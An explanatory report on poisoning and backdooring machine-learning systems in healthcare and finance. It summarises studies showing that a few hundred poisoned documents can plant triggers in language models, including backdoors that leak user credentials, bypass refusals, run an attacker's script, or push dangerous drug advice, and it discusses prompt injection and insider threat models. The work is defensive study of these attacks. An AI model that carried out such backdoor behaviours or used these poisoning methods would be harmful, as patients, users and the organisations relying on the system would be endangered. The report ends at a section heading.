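# Protecting AI systems in sensitive domains from manipulation: data provenance, monitoring and red-teaming

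## What does it mean to design an AI system for hostile manipulation?

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a model that detects tumours on chest X-rays, for example, developers supply many images labelled with the right answers, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. A person who can change the images or labels can therefore change the model. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies this and other attacks on learning systems, along with the defences.

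Hospitals, banks, public agencies and armed forces use AI systems for work in which a wrong answer can do serious damage, and the data often pass through more people and organizations than any builder can vet. Designing for hostile manipulation means assuming that one of them will try to interfere. Security engineers write that assumption down as a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by similar criteria, and also by the type of system and the stage of its life at which the attack happens. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions.

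### Why an attack is not just another error

Developers usually check a machine learning model by testing it on a sample of data held back from training and using the score to predict how it will perform. This works fairly well for accidental errors. If a tired radiologist mislabels a few images, the mistakes pull the model in different directions and largely cancel out. A scanner that drifts out of calibration does more harm, but its images also appear in the test data, so the score falls and someone investigates.

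An attacker can choose which error to cause. All the corrupted examples can train the model toward the same mistake, on a kind of input that rarely appears in the test data.

Suppose that 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 chest X-rays to train one model that flags early lung cancer, and that an attacker has poisoned 250 of the million images. This example adapts a hypothetical case from *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a threat analysis by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026). In the original case, an insider (someone whose ordinary job gives access to the data or the system) slips about 250 images into a training set of a million, and the model starts to miss early cancers in particular demographic groups. This version adds the 50 hospitals, with equal contributions, to keep the arithmetic easy.

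The 250 poisoned images make up 0.025% of the total, too few to matter if they were random labelling mistakes. But they might matter here because they all share one feature and the label "clear", and successful published attacks have used numbers of that order. They are also hard to find by random checks. A reviewer who pulls 1,000 images at random has about a 22% chance of drawing at least one, and needs roughly 12,000 for a 95% chance. If every poisoned image came from a single hospital, 240 images from that hospital would also give a 95% chance. But a reviewer who does not know which hospital it is would have to check 240 images from each of 50 hospitals, which is 12,000 again. These figures assume that the reviewer would recognise a poisoned image on sight.

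A second difference is that engineers can estimate how often a part will fail by accident and add a margin, but they have no such rate for an attacker, who can study the defence before choosing a method. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team defeated 13 existing defences against manipulated inputs by tailoring attacks to them. They add that common learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, so the evidence for most defences is that they have worked in tests so far. A theoretical result that NIST (2026) announced in June also supports continuous monitoring and updating.

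### Three kinds of poisoning, and attacks that leave the model alone

The crudest form of poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. Researchers did this to a spam filter by training it on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail, which raised its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags. These attacks do damage, but they usually show in the standard accuracy figures, and Vassilev and colleagues consider ordinary performance monitoring enough to detect most of them.

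Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers only on a few chosen cases, such as one person's scan or everyone in some subgroup. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it, because a model that gets every case wrong in a group making up 1% of the test set loses at most one percentage point, which could pass for noise. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for the subgroup version.

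A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first published demonstration, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image. Later experimenters fooled face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and by the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy so that the model passes its tests. The poison budget, which is the number of samples the attacker can insert or alter, limits what the attack can achieve.

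A backdoor attacker normally needs access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger, which gives the defender a second chance to catch the attack. If the trigger is a characteristic of the patient, such as a demographic trait, the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the later X-ray, and the defender loses that second chance. The attack then differs little from targeted poisoning.

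All three differ from evasion, which is the manipulation of a single input at run time. In evasion, the model itself is sound, but someone alters one X-ray, perhaps too slightly for a radiologist to see, and the model misreads it. The model still reads the next patient's X-ray as usual. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so it affects every matching input until someone repairs or replaces the model.

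Language models face a run-time attack of their own, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. Discarding the malicious input stops a run-time attack, but it doesn't prevent the next one or repair a poisoned model.

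### Where data enters a system's life

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, divides an AI system's life into six stages, from planning to operation. It lists a risk from the data supply chain at all six, and a risk of malicious modification at every stage after planning. A slightly different division makes it easier to see who has access to which parts of the system.

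Data collection is the stage most open to manipulation. Anyone who can publish a web page can potentially add to the training data of a model trained on the public web. Some web datasets are only lists of addresses, and an address can change owners after a curator checks it but before a developer downloads from it. Hospital data also have many contributors, although they look better protected. Radiology technicians, records staff, analysts and research coordinators all add to them in their daily work.

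The next stage is labelling, where a specialist, a contractor or a program attaches the right answer to each example. An insider at this stage can change the answers. Outsiders usually cannot, but they may be able to submit manipulated examples that somebody else then labels correctly. This is called clean-label poisoning, and it cannot be detected by reviewing the labels alone.

Another company has often done a large model's pretraining, the long first round of training on broad data. A bank or hospital that starts from such a model inherits any flaws in it, including backdoors. Fine-tuning the model on the buyer's own clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite some that survived fine-tuning and others that survived additional safety training.

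Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or agent, using example answers and human ratings. The datasets are much smaller than those used for pretraining, and developers may deliberately gather them from many people. Any of them could submit dishonest examples or ratings.

After deployment, the system keeps taking in new material. In telemedicine, some of it comes directly from patients, according to *SoK*, a survey by Chang, Liu and colleagues of research on health-care AI security up to 2025. At this stage, outsiders can manipulate individual inputs and any external documents the system reads.

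Retraining can give attackers a way to change a model, because it adds run-time data to the training set. Builders retrain to keep up with data drift, a change over time in the data a system receives. Drift happens with or without an attacker, and a model that never updates becomes less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that retrain on sensor readings to account for normal wear. An attacker who feeds in false readings during retraining can teach the detector to accept them. The real poisoning cases they list, against a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all hit systems that kept learning after release. The NSA advises holding new data and user feedback to the same security standards as the original training data.

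Chang and colleagues asked 106 US health-care workers to rate how feasible it would be for various actors to access or alter training data. Cybercriminals averaged 5.14, cloud providers 4.92, health-care practitioners 4.78 and patients 2.19. These ratings are impressions, and only about 1% of respondents worked in IT administration, so the exact order means little. Still, the small gap between criminals and staff or suppliers is notable.

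### Hashes, signatures, federated learning and retrieval

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one pixel of an X-ray changes the code. If a hospital records the hash when it exports an image, the training team can compute it again on arrival, and a mismatch means that the file changed on the way. A match means only that the file hasn't changed since export, so an image that someone poisoned before then will pass.

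An attacker who can replace both the image and its recorded hash will also pass the hash check. Digital signatures address this problem. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign their revision, and keeping the history in a record that allows additions but no deletions. The result is provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and what people did to it. Provenance shows whose key was used to sign an image, but it doesn't prove that the image is genuine.

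Sometimes data cannot leave the hospital that holds it. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes into a shared model and sends it back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats. Keeping the X-rays at each hospital helps protect privacy, but it also prevents the central team from inspecting them. A compromised hospital can also send a malicious update directly, without poisoning any images.

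In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. An organisation can then correct the system by editing a document, without retraining the model. Anyone else with permission to edit the documents can also change the system's answers.

### What makes a domain sensitive

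Serious harm, such as a missed cancer or a wrongly refused benefit, is the obvious criterion for calling a domain sensitive. But defence is hard mostly because evidence of a model's errors arrives slowly and is incomplete. An online shop learns within days that its recommendations have stopped working, but a lender may wait years to find out which loans default, and a tumour that a model overlooked may be found only at a much later scan. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that tampering with a radiology model would typically go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and for more than a year under federated learning. These estimates come from scenario analysis, not observed attacks, so they are best read as informed guesses.

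Confidentiality adds to the delay. Privacy rules such as the US health-privacy law HIPAA and the EU's GDPR exist for good reasons, but they can restrict the comparisons across patients and institutions that would reveal a pattern. Having many contributors makes the pattern harder to see and gives an attacker more places to start. With 50 hospitals, each might see a handful of missed cancers and blame bad luck, because none could easily compare its cases with those at the other 49.

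### Prevent, detect, contain, recover

No single safeguard covers all of this, so a defence must aim to prevent poisoned data from getting in, detect what gets in anyway, limit the damage it does before anyone notices, and recover afterwards. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists six similar functions for general cybersecurity from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The last four correspond roughly to the four aims, and the first two cover the groundwork of deciding who is responsible and what needs protecting.

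| Practice | Main aim | Other aims it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Recording provenance | Prevent: builders can refuse data without a valid record | Recover: staff can trace a bad batch and the models trained on it |
| Checking data and models before use | Detect | Prevent: suspect data never reach training, and suspect models never reach users |
| Monitoring in operation | Detect | Contain: an alarm can suspend automatic decisions |
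| Limiting what a model can read and do | Contain | Prevent: fewer people can reach the documents it reads |
| Keeping earlier data and models, with a rehearsed plan | Recover | Contain: staff can switch quickly to an older version |
| Red-team exercises | Test all four | |

A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack that tests whether defences detect and respond to it. It does not prevent attacks by itself, but it shows which of the other measures in the table work in practice.

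Containment is probably the least familiar of the four. Vassilev and colleagues recommend containing language models by designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output. For the X-ray model, containment could mean letting it move suspicious images up a radiologist's queue but never close a case without a human reading.

Recovery depends on having kept the original training data and a record of where they came from. Techniques exist that use the data to trace a model's bad behaviour to the training examples responsible, and the record lets the team act on the result. Suppose the 250 images all came from one hospital. With a signed record, the team can set aside that hospital's 20,000 images, retrain on the other 980,000, and start asking who had access. Without a record, it has no good way to decide which of its million images to trust.

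## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Experiments since late 2025 suggest that the success of a backdoor attack depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, and a few hundred can be enough. Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large language models look fairly safe. Developers train bigger models on more text, and even 0.1% of a very large collection is more than most attackers could hope to insert. The number of examples needed varies a lot with the behaviour the attacker wants. Further training on clean data removes some backdoors but barely weakens others.

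### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and about 260 billion for the largest.

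The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. These documents taught the models a simple backdoor, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. To separate the effects of model size and data size, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The team trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

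The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

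The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or fewer than two in every million. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about 22 times the share, yet they worked no better there. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the research suggest that they worked slightly worse, with a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others. The charts also show that the backdoor usually emerged after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text it had trained on in between.

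Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, so the team also tested a switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, using new data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. The main exception came when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment. The model then needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because learning depends on how many separate adjustments include them.

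### Fine-tuning needs fewer examples, but how many varies

A hospital or bank is much more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public service, to switch to German in response to a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples for the same success rate, though they warn that other formulas could fit the data. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

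This makes large fine-tuning datasets harder to check by hand. Suppose an attacker has inserted 70 poisoned examples. A reviewer who reads 100 random examples from a dataset of 1,000 will almost certainly see at least one of them. If the dataset has 100,000 examples, the chance is about 7%.

None of these numbers is a safe threshold for another system. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model. When Souly and colleagues lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, reports a reliable backdoor from 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

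The backdoor in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) needed far more poisoned examples. It made an agent carry out the user's request correctly while also sending the user's credentials to an attacker. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset. Success became common at around 1,000. Chance mattered a great deal near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

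Clean data did little to stop this backdoor, but it helped hide it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who adds a little poisoned data to someone else's large, clean dataset gets this concealment without extra effort.

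### When the percentage still matters

Clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, likely because almost none of it contains the trigger. The model learns how to handle ordinary text from a million ordinary documents, but nothing in them contradicts what it learns about the trigger from the poisoned documents.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a more formal account, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. They calculate how far a trigger must shift the input for an attack to succeed when a share π of the data is poisoned. If the model uses fixed features, the required trigger strength grows as 1/π^(1/2). If it learns its own features, as modern networks do, training builds a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as 1/π^(1/4). Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong with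 fixed features, but only about 3 times as strong with learned ones. In both cases, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to π², so it is tiny when π is small.

Experiments with small networks on standard image datasets also showed that feature learning lowers the strength an attacker needs. But the theory doesn't fully explain the result for language models. It predicts that an attack gets harder as the poisoned share shrinks, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same and found almost no such effect.

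Adding clean data helps against attacks that aim to degrade a model's overall performance, because the damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, but it does little against a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on text with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data, which varied with model size and training time.

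An example from medical fine-tuning falls between these two cases. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used discharge notes from real intensive-care patients, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They asked models to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, suggest drugs, and list diagnostic tests. The poisoned training answers argued against the vaccine, added the dangerous combination of ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin to the prescription, or ordered unnecessary scans.

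OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of test patients after fine-tuning on clean answers, but for only 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Poisoning also raised the rate at which it recommended dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 60.2%, and the rate at which it recommended MRIs from 45.5% to 97.0%. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer open model than the Llama 2 versions also tested, recommended dangerous drug combinations even more often after poisoning, with its rate rising from 5.5% to 94.5%.

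Standard medical exams did little to reveal the poisoning. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three question sets, for each of the three tasks. Eight of the nine differences were under four percentage points, and some favoured the poisoned model. In the ninth, the model with the poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, while its clean version scored 67.7%. That gap is probably not due to chance. But a clean model fine-tuned for a different task scored 61.6% on the same questions, so a hospital with only the poisoned model would have no reason to find 61.2% suspicious.

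This attack needed much more poisoned data than the backdoors did. The figures above come from models trained only on poisoned answers. When the team mixed in clean answers, harmful advice increased steadily with the poisoned share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at around 75%. The experiment had no secret trigger, so clean and poisoned answers gave opposite advice about the same kind of patient, and the clean ones could counteract the poisoned ones. Because the team varied the poisoned percentage of a small training set, the results don't distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned answers from the effect of their share. The realistic attacker here would fine-tune a whole model and distribute it, rather than slip a few records into a hospital's own data.

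### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous planted behaviour than gibberish, a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which works by issuing commands to a computer. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can mark.

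The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user's own request can contain such a path, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model's release, and the defender has no planted trigger to intercept. The same is true of a demographic trigger in an X-ray model.

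These are the attack success rates at the end of post-training, with 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | Company-name path, at least once in 32 tries | Company-name path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

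Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures, arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-try figures are a better guide to how often any one request would go wrong. Both sets of figures are averages, and individual runs varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company-name path, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

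Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they never issued the malicious command in response to a standard set of command-line requests. They issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on versions of the attack prompts without the trigger.

The figures in the table come from poison written as ordinary prose. Poison that imitated chat transcripts was much weaker, reaching 3.2% for the company-name path and 0.0% for the rare string at 4 billion parameters. The prose poison is also harder for filters to spot.

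Hu and colleagues also reduced the share of poisoned data for the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger and one training run at each level. The rate of at least one success in 32 tries fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poison to 0.8% at 0.01%, but was 1.4% at 0.0005%, the lowest level, which was about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. Less poison should not work better, and the team attributes the rise to noise. At the lowest level, about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts (0.07%) produced a malicious command. The team saw none on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real but very weak.

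### Why the two pretraining studies are hard to compare

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and let the amount of clean text grow with the model. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues instead fixed the poisoning rate at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is about 100 million tokens of poison, nearly 240 times as much as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The two studies therefore don't necessarily agree that a few hundred thousand tokens are enough, even though the lowest dose that still had any effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments, 0.0005%, looks close to Souly and colleagues' 0.00016%.

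The tests also differed. Souly and colleagues looked for gibberish during and at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues looked for one exact command after three further stages of training. Those stages could have altered the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues ran a few models with exactly 250 poisoned documents, and the attack success rate was 0.0% at every size. This suggests that a command is harder to plant than gibberish, but the comparison isn't quite fair because their 250 documents, averaging about 200 tokens each, contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text as the other team's 250. By volume, the closest match is their run with 2,500 documents, which gave the 1.4% result. The command looks harder to plant by either measure, but how much harder is unclear.

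Their results also don't settle whether this behaviour depends on the number of documents with the rare string or on their share of the training text. Three of their runs used 50,000 such documents, and the larger models trained on more text. The final success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These rates should be similar if only the number mattered, or fall steadily with model size if only the share did. With one run per size, noise is again the most likely explanation.

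In both studies, though, larger models were no harder to poison. In one, a fixed number of poisoned documents worked equally well on larger models trained on more clean data. In the other, larger models were more vulnerable when the amounts of poison and text were the same.

### Which backdoors survive clean training

Developers normally give a pretrained model extensive clean training before releasing it, so a backdoor matters only if it survives that training. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate declined slowly. Models that had learned the backdoor equally well from different mixtures of data lost it at different speeds, and the team could not explain why.

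Results differed much more in post-training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, June 2026) fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough to create a backdoor that bypassed refusal more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then cut the attack success rate to near zero in every model. But when Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, their backdoor hardly changed.

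| Study | Where the backdoor entered | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Resumed pretraining | Switch to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Comply with harmful requests | Preference training on harmless answers | Near zero |
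| Hu and colleagues (4 billion parameters, company-name path) | Pretraining | Run an attacker's command | Preference training on harmless answers | 91.3%, from 92.0% |
| Hu and colleagues (same model) | Pretraining | Run an attacker's command | Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7%, from 91.3% |

Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor in the first row of the table with pretraining data and still removed it almost completely. This counts against one possible explanation, that backdoors from pretraining are harder to remove.

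Whether the clean data cover the planted behaviour may explain the results better. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them, and training it to answer German questions in English directly opposes a switch to German. But preference data about polite and harmless conversation don't cover which commands an agent should run. Earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, which Souly and colleagues summarise, fit this pattern. A gibberish backdoor from pretraining survived post-training, while backdoors that bypassed refusal mostly did not. The last row of the table fits less well, because reinforcement learning on command-line tasks covers the right kind of behaviour but had no effect. This may be because there were only 200 training tasks and none was designed to include the trigger.

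Hu and colleagues' more effective poison states the link between trigger and command as a fact, and they think the model may learn it as a belief. Clean training can then teach the model to use its tools without correcting that belief. Their clean supervised fine-tuning strengthened the attack, from 30.2% to 92.0%, presumably because the model had to learn to act as an agent before it could act on what it had read.

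Differences in training settings and the amount of poison could also be responsible. Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for preference training and half the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so their training may have changed the models more. It also had to overcome only 90 poisoned examples, compared with roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in a corpus with 0.1% poison. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. If coverage matters most, defenders would need a good guess at what the attacker planted to choose the right clean data.

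A success rate near zero does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data, even at 4% of the refusals, had no effect after clean preference training. Poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5% of the pairs, gave a 92.8% attack success rate. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, and then 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. If preference training had completely erased the earlier poison, adding it should have made no difference. The team concludes that clean training deactivates such a backdoor rather than eliminating it.

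The effect was more pronounced with an older and more elaborate method of preference training, in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Poisoning the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, even at 5%. Combined with fine-tuning poison, it worked well on the larger models but had no effect on the smallest. A round of clean preference training between the two stages largely prevented the revival.

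These percentages refer to different datasets, so they can't be added up, and comparing them reveals little about which route is easiest for an attacker. A builder who buys fine-tuning examples from one supplier and preference data from another could test each supplier's data with everything else clean, find no problem in either test, and still end up with a model that has a working backdoor. Only a test of the whole training sequence would catch it.

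### What the experiments leave out

The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extrapolating from their results, Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, while Anthropic, in its summary, says only that it is unclear how far the pattern extends. Many developers now add a phase of training on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poisoning is unknown.

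The planted behaviours were also simple. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are easy to define and count. An attacker in a sensitive domain might prefer subtler behaviour, such as a model understating the risk of one group of borrowers, or a coding assistant adding a different security flaw to each program. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. The gap between their 250 documents and Hu and colleagues' weak results with small amounts of poisoned data suggests that they might.

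In all the pretraining experiments, the researchers also put the poison into the training data themselves, usually spread at random. Real attackers have to get their text collected and past any filters, and they rarely control when the model trains on it. That timing can matter. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. On that view, needing so little poison matters less for attackers on the open web than for insiders, who already have access and mainly need to keep their changes small.

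Apart from the small image tests by Seddik and Seddik, this evidence concerns language models, and none of the experiments trained a medical imaging model. It is therefore plausible but untested that 250 poisoned images among the 50 hospitals' million chest X-rays would be enough for a successful attack.

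## Who could poison a system in a sensitive domain, and has anyone done it?

Many people could poison a hospital's or a bank's AI system, including some who have no direct access to the model. But there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a clinical, financial or government model in use. The known attacks hit services open to the public, such as chatbots and spam filters, and the detailed scenarios for sensitive domains are hypothetical.

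### Starting from access

For data poisoning, it is easier to start a threat model from who has access than from an imagined enemy, such as a hostile state. A hospital can list everyone who is able to add to or change its training data, but can only guess at their motives. The list also helps with outsiders, because a criminal who steals a technician's password can do whatever the technician could. The table below combines the kinds of attacker that Abtahi et al. and Chang et al. describe in health care.

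| Position | What they could change | What usually limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical and laboratory staff | Scans, test results and notes, in the course of daily work | They reach only their own institution's data, and not the training code |
| Annotators | Labels, example answers and ratings | They may not choose which items they label |
| Partner institutions | Their own share of a joint dataset, or their updates in federated learning | They cannot see or edit other partners' data |
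| Vendors | The model itself, before the buyer receives it | The buyer's tests, the contract and the vendor's reputation |
| Cloud providers | Stored data, and possibly the training run and finished model | Contracts, encryption and access logs |
| Outside criminals | Public web data, and anything that a stolen account can reach | They have to get in and stay unnoticed |

How annotation work is organised can matter as much as who does it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied what one dishonest annotator could do to a chatbot. In the public dataset they used, the same person wrote a prompt and then chose the better of two answers from a model. Such an annotator could therefore put a trigger in the prompt and mark the harmful answer as better, but could not write the answers or control the later stage of training, when a separate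 reward model does the scoring. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompts and another rank the answers. This would cost little, and an attacker would then have to control both people or get lucky.

Some insiders have a financial motive. Chang and colleagues note that an insurer's profits may depend on what a model predicts, and that a dishonest clinician could use a manipulated model to justify unnecessary procedures. They cite a US Department of Justice action against 193 people, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, over health-care fraud with $1.6 billion in actual losses. That was ordinary fraud, but it shows that some people with clinical access will abuse it for money.

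Researchers usually make the milder assumption that a cloud provider is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the training as agreed but tries to learn private information from the data. A hospital that adopts this assumption will encrypt its records but may never check whether the provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's systems, has altered them.

### Three hypothetical attacks on health care

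Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios, and rated their confidence in each. They rated none "high", which required direct support from health-care experiments. They rated five "medium", meaning that the support comes from similar studies in other fields, and three "low".

Abtahi and colleagues describe a medium-confidence scenario in which an insider has access to a hospital's image archive. The hospital regularly retrains a pneumonia detector on images from the archive, and the insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned ones to a training set of about a million. The detector starts to miss pneumonia in one demographic group. Because medicine already has many such disparities, staff may attribute the errors to ordinary bias and not look for an attacker. Abtahi and colleagues don't explain how the poisoned images get their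 false labels. If the labels come from radiologists' reports, the insider may have to alter the reports too, or find images that mislead the model even with correct labels.

In another scenario, 20 to 50 hospitals use federated learning to jointly train a model that classifies pathology slides, and an attacker controls one of them. That hospital sends updates that make the shared model misclassify certain rare cancers at every site. The central server can limit the influence of updates that look unusual, but Abtahi and colleagues cite attacks that keep malicious updates within the normal range. The problem is also hard to trace afterwards, because privacy rules restrict inspection of a hospital's data and its individual updates.

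The third scenario begins at a vendor that sells a medical foundation model, a general model that each buyer adapts to its own needs. A foreign intelligence service, a competitor or a rogue employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples to the pretraining data, and 50 to 200 institutions then install the model. Each institution sees only a few of the failures, and its contract may prevent it from examining the model closely. The vendor has legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet. Abtahi and colleagues compare this to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised a software company's build process and so reached thousands of its customers. The comparison fits the route into hospitals well, but it is less certain that a backdoor would still work after each buyer's fine-tuning. In experiments, some backdoors survived fine-tuning and others didn't.

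Building a model in-house would not remove the risk from vendors, because in-house teams usually start from someone else's pretrained model and rely on outside software and cloud services. Abtahi and colleagues add that in-house teams tend to have fewer security specialists than a large vendor.

The detection delays in these scenarios, such as 6 to 12 months for the image archive, are expert estimates. The longest is 3 to 5 years, for a poisoned system that allocates donor organs. The United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year and the outcomes take years to appear, so a modest bias would be slow to show up in the statistics. The reasoning is sensible, but a hospital shouldn't plan around the exact figures.

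### Do the cited studies support the numbers?

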